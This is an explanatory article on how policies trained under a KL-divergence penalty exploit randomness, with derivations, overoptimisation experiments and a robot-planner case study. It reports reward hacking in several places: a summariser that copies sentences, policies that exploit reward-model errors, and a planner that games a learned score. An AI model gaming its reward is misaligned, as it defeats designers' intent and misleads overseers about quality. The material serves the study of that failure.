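# How reinforcement learning policies exploit randomness under a KL-divergence penalty

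## The KL-regularised objective and the price of changing a choice

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule assigns the action a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Training adjusts the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy over text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program draws the next token at random from those probabilities.

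Developers who train language models this way often subtract a penalty from the score to keep the policy from drifting into strange behaviour that happens to score well. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty prevents much of the drift, but KL divergence measures only how improbable the new behaviour is under the reference policy. A policy can therefore change in ways that matter without taking any single step that would be unusual for the reference. Research on these loopholes is spread across information theory, experiments with learned rewards and work on AI safety, and no one paper treats them as a single subject.

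### A language model that continues stories

An early experiment at OpenAI has all the parts in a simple form. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it further on books. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write the next 24. Human labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation from each set of four. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores continuations to predict which one labellers would pick. They then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-2 towards continuations with high scores.

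The reference policy is the book-trained GPT-2 before reinforcement learning. Training raises the reward model's score, the *proxy reward*, which only approximates what the designers want. The *true utility* is what they want, something like a cheerful continuation that still makes sense and belongs to the story. Training does not measure this directly.

The approximation was good enough for cheerful stories, where labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. It was worse when the same team trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the team intended, perhaps because copied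 sentences are quick to check.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a reward, this is usually called *reward hacking*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that scores poorly on the true reward but well on a substitute that is easier to obtain.

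The most obvious reason for the penalty is the risk of reward hacking. A reward model trained on ordinary text is reliable only near ordinary text, so a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty for this reason. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty for part of the task. Their labellers judged style, and keeping the policy close to the reference policy was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

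Another argument for the KL penalty applies even when the reward is flawless. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising expected reward alone has a degenerate solution, which is to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring response. Few people want a language model that always gives the same response, even if it is the best one. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the best output, but add that a full distribution still provides a usable measure of the model's uncertainty.

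There is also a safety argument for the KL penalty that applies to agents in general. Reward-optimal behaviour can include seizing control over anything that threatens the reward. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) describes staying close to a familiar base policy as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, though this means giving up the optimal ones.

Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it and that the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 have no reference policy. When his own team trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and they left it out. He links the change partly to verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks a mathematical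 answer, which he considers much less prone to this kind of failure than learned reward models.

### The objective and its solution

Write π for the trained policy, ρ for the reference policy and y for a complete response to some prompt. The KL divergence of π from ρ is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) ),

with the sum over all possible responses. The logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become, and the formula averages those logarithms over the responses that the trained policy itself produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and any difference makes it positive. It is infinite if the trained policy ever produces something that the reference could never produce.

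The penalised objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ),

where r is the proxy reward and E is the average over the trained policy's responses. The penalty coefficient β works as an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference has to bring in at least 0.1 units of reward to be worthwhile. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for human-preference rewards and for verifiable ones; only the source of r differs. (Practical algorithms optimise something that approximates this formula.)

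Designers can replace the penalty with a *KL budget* B and maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ B. Ziegler and colleagues did something close to this for their stories. They adjusted β during training to reach a target KL of 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for a related task that rewarded vivid description.

The best policy under the penalty has an exact form. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

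q(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This operation is *exponential tilting*. To see that q is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and the terms in ρ cancel:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique best policy and β log Z is the best attainable value. The one condition is that Z is finite, which is always true if there are finitely many possible responses or the reward has an upper limit. This identity appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). Dymetman (2026) derives the same optimum in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, using only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative.

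The budget version leads to the same family of policies. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the tilted form from a Lagrangian, the standard method for optimising under a constraint. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller β and a stronger tilt.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior belief about what a good response looks like, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and q is the posterior. Under this interpretation, a small β means strong trust in the reward.

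GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive a formula that makes the tilt easy to compute by hand. For any two responses a and b, the constant Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and

log( q(a) / q(b) ) = log( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

A difference in reward, divided by β, adds to the log odds. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward for *a* is 0.3 higher than the reward for *b*. This adds 3 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20. If the reference produced *a* and *b* equally often, the optimal policy produces *a* about 20 times as often as *b*. If the reference produced *a* once for every million times it produced *b*, the optimal policy raises that to about 20 per million, and the reward for *a* would have to be about 1.4 higher for the two to be equally likely.

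If a and b score the same, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. When β is small, even a trivial difference in score changes the ratio greatly. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

So far the policy has picked a whole response at once. A language model really draws one token after another, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log ratio for the response splits into one log ratio per token. Averaging over responses gives the *chain rule*:

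KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ ρ(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ].

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token divergences, where the expectation is over text that the trained policy writes (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). A position where the trained and reference policies give the same probabilities adds zero, and a position that the trained policy reaches one time in ten contributes a tenth of its divergence. Training software often applies the penalty to each token as β times that token's log ratio, while the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response.

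### The price of steering

Suppose the reward favours some event: the response opens with a compliment, say, or the heroine of the story is called Anna. Let p be the probability of the event under the reference policy, and suppose training raises it to p′. The least this can cost is

p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log( (1 − p′)/(1 − p) ).

No policy can make this change with a smaller KL divergence, because of the data-processing inequality, a textbook result that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists among its basic facts. Discarding information can shrink the divergence between two distributions but never increase it. If we discard everything about the response except whether the event happened, each policy reduces to a two-way choice, in which the event has probability p under the original policy and p′ under the new one. The formula above is the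 KL divergence between these two-way choices.

A policy reaches this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every response in which the event happens by p′/p, and the probability of every other response by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). The log ratio then takes only two values, and their average equals the formula. This is exponential tilting again, with a reward that depends only on whether the event happens. A result of Dymetman's implies that every other policy with the same p′ has a higher KL divergence.

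When p′ = 1, the minimum KL divergence is log(1/p). A policy reaches this minimum by *conditioning* on the event, which means keeping only the responses in which it happens, in their old proportions. The appendix to *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing scanned text in databases, proves this in a few lines. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information projection and Large deviation* use the same equality to study how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. Other measures give the same value as KL divergence here. *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles* (2020) proves that every measure satisfying its axioms for a relative entropy gives −log p when all the probability moves to one outcome of probability p.

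The same quantity is also used to measure achievement. The essay *Measuring Optimization Power* scores an outcome as the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random draw would do as well. The score is in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

Some invented cases give a feel for the sizes involved:

| Change | Reference probability | New probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
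| A fair coin always lands heads | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| One of 1,000 equally likely options becomes certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 |
| The same option comes up half the time | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 2.8 |
| Twenty fair binary choices all go a particular way | 1 in 2 for each | 1 for each | 13.9 |
| A choice that the reference makes all but one time in a million always goes the other way | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 13.8 |

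The last two rows have almost the same KL penalty because twenty fair choices have 2²⁰ possible outcomes, just over a million, so any particular combination has roughly a one-in-a-million chance under the reference. Reversing the near-certain choice changes only one thing, and the change is conspicuous because the policy now always does what the reference almost never did. Fixing the twenty fair choices gives control over twenty things, and at each one the policy does something that the reference does half the time. A person reading a single response would have no reason to find any of those choices odd.

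A policy can therefore control a choice with little KL divergence when the reference policy leaves that choice to chance. If the reference is evenly split between two options, always choosing either one adds 0.69 nats. If the reference strongly favours one option, always choosing that option adds almost nothing, while always choosing the other adds more the stronger the preference. A budget of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful stories, is enough to fix fourteen fair binary choices in a 24-token continuation, or to guarantee a single event with a reference probability of about one in 22,000.

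Small changes follow the same pattern. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives the general rule that the divergence grows with the square of a small change to a model's internal state. For a single event with probability p, the divergence is approximately the squared change in probability divided by 2p(1 − p), which is smallest when p is one half. Moving a fair choice from 50% to 55% produces a divergence of 0.005 nats. Raising a 0.1% probability by the same five percentage points produces 0.15 nats by the exact formula, about thirty times as much.

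Even when the reference policy chooses at random, forcing a particular outcome can add a large KL penalty. If the reference picks evenly among 1,000 options, always picking the same one gives a divergence of 6.9 nats, because each option is improbable. But a reward seldom depends on one exact option. Picking evenly among the 500 higher-scoring options gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats, the same as fixing the result of a fair coin flip.

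Eliminating an event also adds to the KL divergence from the reference policy. For an event of probability p, the increase is log(1/(1 − p)), which is tiny when the event is rare. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never produce a curse. If the reference policy curses in one response out of a hundred, removing every such response adds 0.01 nats. Removing a useful safety warning that appears equally often would add the same amount. The divergence depends only on p and p′, so it is the same whether the event is trivial or disastrous.

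### Sampling, chance and error

"Randomness" here can mean the policy's own sampling, chance in the environment, or error in the score, and these behave quite differently.

The KL divergences above apply to the policy's own sampling. Say the story model calls its heroine Anna half the time and Maria half the time. The choice comes from the model's own token probabilities, which training can change directly. Calling her Anna every time adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence.

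Some of the randomness in an interaction comes from the environment rather than the policy, such as a reader's reply between two passages of a story, a dice roll in a game, or a server that fails to respond. Given the same history and the same action, the probabilities of these events are identical under the trained policy and the reference, so they cancel in the log ratio for the whole interaction. The divergence therefore measures only changes in the policy's own actions. However far the policy moves from the reference, it cannot make a die more likely to land on six, though it can change which bets it places on the die.

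Error in the score is the gap between the proxy reward and the true utility. Some of it starts as noise in human judgement. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four continuations themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers on sentiment only 38% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. A reward model trained on such labels will learn some of this noise along with the preferences. After training, it gives the same response the same score every time, so what looks like noise to the designers is a stable feature of the reward that reinforcement learning can find. Checking ordinary samples will not always reveal these errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues stress that if errors occur on outputs that the original model rarely produces, a sample of its typical outputs will contain hardly any.

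Suppose the reward model scores stories about Anna 0.3 higher than the same stories about Maria, for no reason a reader would endorse. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy names the heroine Anna in 95% of stories, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is half a nat.

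## Selecting among the reference policy's random options

A language model asked the same question a thousand times gives many different answers, and reinforcement learning can shift probability towards the high-scoring ones with little KL divergence. This can improve the model's answers, but it can also do some damage by reducing their variety, even when the scores are accurate. Errors in the scores can do more damage, because the top-scoring answer out of many is often one whose score is too high.

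### Lost variety under a correct reward

The log-ratio formula of GX-Chen and colleagues shows how strongly the optimal policy responds to reward. For example, a program might give a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, with β set to 0.1. The reward gap divided by β is 10, so the optimal policy's log odds of answering correctly are 10 higher than the reference policy's, and its odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high. If the reference policy answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, its odds are 1 to 999. The optimal policy's odds are then about 22 to 1, so it answers correctly 96% of the time, at a KL divergence of 6.4 nats from the reference policy.

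Training is meant to make higher-reward outputs more likely, but when β is small, even differences in reward that hardly matter have a large effect. If the reference policy writes two good stories equally often and their rewards are 0.9 and 1.0, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 writes the better one about 22,000 times as often as the other. It almost never writes the other story, even though that story is also good and both rewards may be accurate.

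Options that earn equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, even when those probabilities are unequal. Suppose the reference policy solves a mathematics problem by algebra 99 times for every time it solves it by geometry. A checker that gives a reward of 1 to any correct solution will eliminate the wrong answers, but the optimal policy will still use algebra 99 times out of 100.

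If two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the trained policy produces more often. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log probability. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the better response had a reward of 1.0 against 0.75, and its reference log probability was lower by 1.9. The formula gives equal probabilities at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's more common response did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

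Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*, when the policy concentrates on one response, or one kind of response, although several are good. Korbak and colleagues had traced it to maximising reward without a penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a later version of their paper, that the penalty often fails to prevent it. When β is small, or when correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy itself tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, so a better training algorithm would only reach that policy more reliably.

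*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every action the reference might take. That probability can be one in 10⁴³, so a user would never see the action. The mathematics in the two papers is consistent, and their conclusions seem to conflict only because they use "collapse" in different senses.

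In a deliberately simple experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of values for β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularised runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

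The formula explains a preference for 1 but not any run that settled on 2, since equal rewards should have left the odds unchanged. Something in the training process must therefore reduce variety more than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, in which case training optimises for the closest policy that the network can represent. Closeness depends on the policy's distance from the reference and on its average reward multiplied by 1/β. When β is small, the reward term dominates, and a narrow policy that is correct slightly more often beats a varied one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected return, and proposes scaling by inverse probability as the remedy.

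### Restoring variety by changing the reward

If the optimum is the problem, one can change the reward until the optimum is varied. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It works on a batch of sampled responses. The designer chooses a threshold for a good response. Among the responses above it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Every other good response y then gets a new reward:

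r(z) + β log( ρ(z) / ρ(y) ).

Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. Exponential tilting multiplies ρ(y) by a factor that, under the new reward, contains 1/ρ(y). The reference probability therefore cancels, and every good response becomes as likely as the anchor. In the mathematics example, with β = 0.1, the geometric solution gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 99, or about 0.46, and the optimal policy uses the two methods equally often.

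With MARA, the model learned the required format in many runs of the two-number task while still producing 1 and 2 about equally often. The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and scored its answers with a second reward model not used in training. Two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60, against 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms. The MARA versions also gave more distinct kinds of answer, averaging 4.1 and 4.6 against 4.0 and 3.9. But on one measure of variety in meaning, all the trained models scored below the original, and one version of MARA scored lowest. In a drug-discovery task, MARA found 6,834 high-reward molecules and the usual method found 6,569, but MARA's molecules fell into somewhat fewer structural groups.

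These gains in quality and variety are modest, and they depend on a threshold that separates good responses from bad ones. Above the threshold, MARA cancels the reference policy's influence. If the reward model mistakenly scores a rare response above the threshold, MARA makes that response as common as the best-known good answer.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

The log-ratio formula also holds when the reward is wrong, as in the example of Anna and Maria. *GARDO* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images. If two images are equally likely under the reference policy and the proxy reward scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

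Selecting responses for high scores favors those whose random errors raised their scores. The more candidates there are, the more error is likely to have raised the winner's score. If the policy drew responses without regard to their scores, the errors would average out, because some responses are scored too high and others too low.

*Best-of-n sampling* shows this in its simplest form. The reference policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. There is no training at all. The result still counts as a new policy, and if no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the reference is at most

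log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking responses by score. A response's rank u is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. The winner of n draws is n uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to land at rank u as a single draw, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over winners gives the formula. At n = 16, the result is 1.8 nats. Guaranteeing a response in the top sixteenth would take log 16, or 2.8 nats. Best-of-16 needs less because its winner is in the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time. Once n is large, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.69 nats.

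In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate how much of the winner's lead is real in a simple case where the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. The true reward's average share of the lead is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, half of the lead is error on average. The winner of 16 candidates then has an average proxy score about 2.5 above the mean and an average true reward 1.25 above it. Selecting by true reward would have given an average of 1.77 above the mean at the same KL divergence of 1.8 nats.

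In this case selection still helps, though true reward rises by less than the score. Stronger selection would help more, and true reward would never fall. True reward can fall only with other kinds of error. For example, the noise may have a different distribution, or the reward model may become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped being true.

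### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring this directly would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

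The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the two part ways. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from selection, and the second is the growing loss from error. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the best-of-n curve from results for up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

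Reward models were more robust to optimisation when they were larger or trained on more data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy was no more prone to exploit the reward model's errors. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy stopped moving away from the reference sooner, much as it would if training had ended early, but its gold score at any given distance from the reference was the same as without the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

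Their data also show why KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has exploited its score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while tiny, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

The 2022 experiment has been influential, but it used a model in place of humans, so it could not capture cases where people's labels fail to reflect what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally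 well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

Gao and colleagues could not neatly describe the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) takes up this question. It models responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and proves that no policy within K nats of a reference policy that ignores reward can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. At about 1.8 nats, the limit is 1.92σ. Picking the best of 16 responses by true reward gains 1.77σ at that divergence, so simple selection comes close to the largest possible gain.

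The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. A reward model trained on M comparisons has data on at most 2M responses, and the best of those can only be so good. The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, so the right KL budget grows with log M. A larger budget adds no gain that the data can support and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

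Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted square root of log M fitted the peak gold score with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, for both best-of-n and exponential tilting. The fit remained good when noise reversed about a third of the labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the tests could not distinguish the two. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Over this 500-fold range of M, the square root of log M rises by only 40%. The team reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, so the result does not show what reinforcement learning would do beyond those sampled responses.

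### A robot planner that exploits its score

The clearest recent demonstration of harmful selection involves a robot rather than a language model. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026, preprint) studies a method called Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). The robot starts from a *cloned policy*, which has learned to imitate recorded behaviour. At each moment, the planner takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps and adds random noise to make 256 variants, which a reward model scores. The planner averages the variants, giving more weight to high scorers, executes the first action of the average, and then repeats the process.

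The planner weights each variant in proportion to exp(score/λ). This is exponential tilting, with λ as β and the 256 random variants as the reference policy, so the planner is KL-regularised by construction. A smaller λ favours high-scoring variants more strongly, and as λ approaches zero the planner picks the variant with the highest score. Even then, the KL divergence of the weights from uniform is at most log 256, or about 5.5 nats.

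Bakshi and Bose used standard simulated tasks. Two involve walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 2,000 comparisons each from crowd workers. In others, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For the arm, they generated labels by computer and also labelled some pairs of video clips themselves without knowing the true scores. They ran the planner on the simulator's true physics, which rules out errors in predicting an action's effects. Gentle search means λ = 3 and hard search means λ = 0.01. The figures are average true returns.

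| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

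Hard search against a learned score did worse than the cloned policy in every row. On the drawer task with human labels, true return fell by 76%. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. In a recorded episode, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle. On Hopper, some of the loss occurs because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses later falls, since even search against the true reward did badly there.

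When the human labeller expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model trained on these labels predicted held-out comparisons better than any other in the study. The damage seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeller could not decide. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they instead dropped the 55 undecided pairs and kept the rest in true order, the drawer never opened. The planner's variants are all small changes to one plan, so choosing among them requires a score that distinguishes close alternatives, which are the pairs the labeller could not decide.

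This also explains why ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary samples is a poor guide to its accuracy among the candidates that the optimiser compares. The drawer's reward model with 500 synthetic labels got 88% of held-out comparisons right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own variants. Hopper's reward model showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation with true reward of 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 across the variants.

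Search helped on the window task, where it raised true return at every amount of labelling, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search. With 2,000 synthetic labels, search no longer did harm on the drawer task but still did on the plate task. Within each task, return followed a curve of the form a d − b d², the shape that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. Return rose before it fell on the walking-robot tasks, but fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks.

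Bakshi and Bose also tested plain best-of-n selection of single actions, with a reward model trained on 500 synthetic pairs. On the drawer, taking one noisy action at each step gave a return of 755, and taking the best of 16 gave 530. On the plate, the returns were 878 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-n beat the single noisy action at every n they tried.

### A limit based on the size of the error

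Bakshi and Bose bound how hard a planner can search before the errors in its score cancel the gain. Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that penalizes large increases in probability more than KL does. If the weights of the 256 variants are scaled to average 1, their chi-squared divergence from uniform weights is the average of (w − 1)², where w is the weight of a variant.

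Each variant also has an error, its score minus its true return. If every score is too high by the same amount, the weights do not change, so only the spread of the errors matters. The apparent gain from selection exceeds the true gain by the average of (w − 1) times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most

error spread × √(chi-squared divergence),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the errors. The worst case occurs when the errors line up with the weights, so that the variants with the most weight are also the most overrated. Subtracting the bound from the apparent gain leaves the gain that the planner can guarantee.

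The square root of chi-squared can grow much faster than KL divergence as selection narrows. Suppose the 256 scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. Averaging the top quarter of the variants gives an apparent gain of about 1.3. The square root of chi-squared is 1.7, so errors can reduce the gain by at most 0.9, and a gain of about 0.4 is guaranteed. Picking the single best variant raises the apparent gain to just under 3, but the square root of chi-squared rises to 16, so errors could reduce the gain by as much as 8. KL divergence rises only from 1.4 to 5.5 nats. With more variants, picking the single best becomes even riskier, because the apparent gain grows very slowly while the possible loss grows with the square root of the number of variants.

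Bakshi and Bose derive the best rule from this bound. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search is guaranteed to produce a gain, and the planner should weight all variants equally. Otherwise, it should replace the exponential weights with weights proportional to how far each score exceeds some cutoff, and give zero weight to variants that score below it. It can then search harder, by lowering λ, until λ times the square root of chi-squared has fallen to the error spread. The planner can compute that product from its own weights.

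The error spread is unknown, so it is estimated by having a person rank 100 pairs of the planner's own variants. The share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the person gives an estimate of the correlation between score and true return. A share of one half means there is no correlation, so no search is done. A share of three quarters corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 and an error spread of 0.71 times the spread of the scores.

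When the true reward ranked those 100 pairs, the rule was the safest fix in the study. With it, the robot opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. When human labels ranked the pairs for the drawer task, the rule selected no search. On these tasks, then, the rule mostly limited the harm done by the planner, and running the cloned policy alone would have done slightly better. The rule scored 357 on HalfCheetah, below the cloned policy's 412, and on the window task its conservative choices missed gains that hard search would have made. It beat the cloned policy only on Hopper, 539 to 502.

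The new weights helped little on their own. With λ fixed at 0.01 on the drawer, they scored 480, compared with 504 for the exponential weights. The two kinds of weights gave similar returns at the same KL divergence, so the benefit came mainly from stopping sooner.

A deployed robot would have no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. When the first author, who had labelled the drawer data, ranked them, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the second author's rankings, the rule did almost no search and the robot succeeded in all 10 runs. A correction for undecided pairs also raised the first author's result to 10 out of 10. The check cannot reveal a mistake shared by the reward model and the person ranking the pairs.

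The guarantee covers only the choice among variants at a single moment, whereas a robot's return also depends on which situations it gets into and on what happens beyond the 20-step plan. All the tasks are simulated, the reward models are small, and most results come from 10 runs. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, for the derivations, the experiment code and the writing, and say they reviewed all of it. The bound is short enough to check by hand, but the experiments still need an independent replication.

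### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* for dealing with overrated responses by repairing the reward model and dropping the KL penalty. In their view, the penalty is a crude form of caution because it discourages good responses far from the reference along with bad ones. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and uses best-of-64 sampling to find the responses it scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower those scores relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in the data. This should lower scores that were guesses while preserving those that the data support.

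The team tested PET by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared its summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

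Without a penalty, policies trained on the ordinary reward model failed badly, but those trained on the pessimistic one did not. A policy 114 nats from the reference can apparently still write decent summaries, which is good evidence that distance alone does not make a policy bad. PET made the penalty unnecessary on this task but did not make the summaries noticeably better, since the pessimistic model without a penalty beat the ordinary model with one by only 0.6 percentage points. PET's lead was clearer on a second task, positive film reviews, at 98.3% against 91.8%.

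The theory behind PET also applies only to best-of-n policies and assumes that the preference data cover the good ones. Best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from its base policy, while the successful policy in the experiment ended up 114 nats from the reference. No theorem explains why the pessimistic scores were still reliable at that distance. A different task or a longer training run might have exposed errors that best-of-64 had missed.

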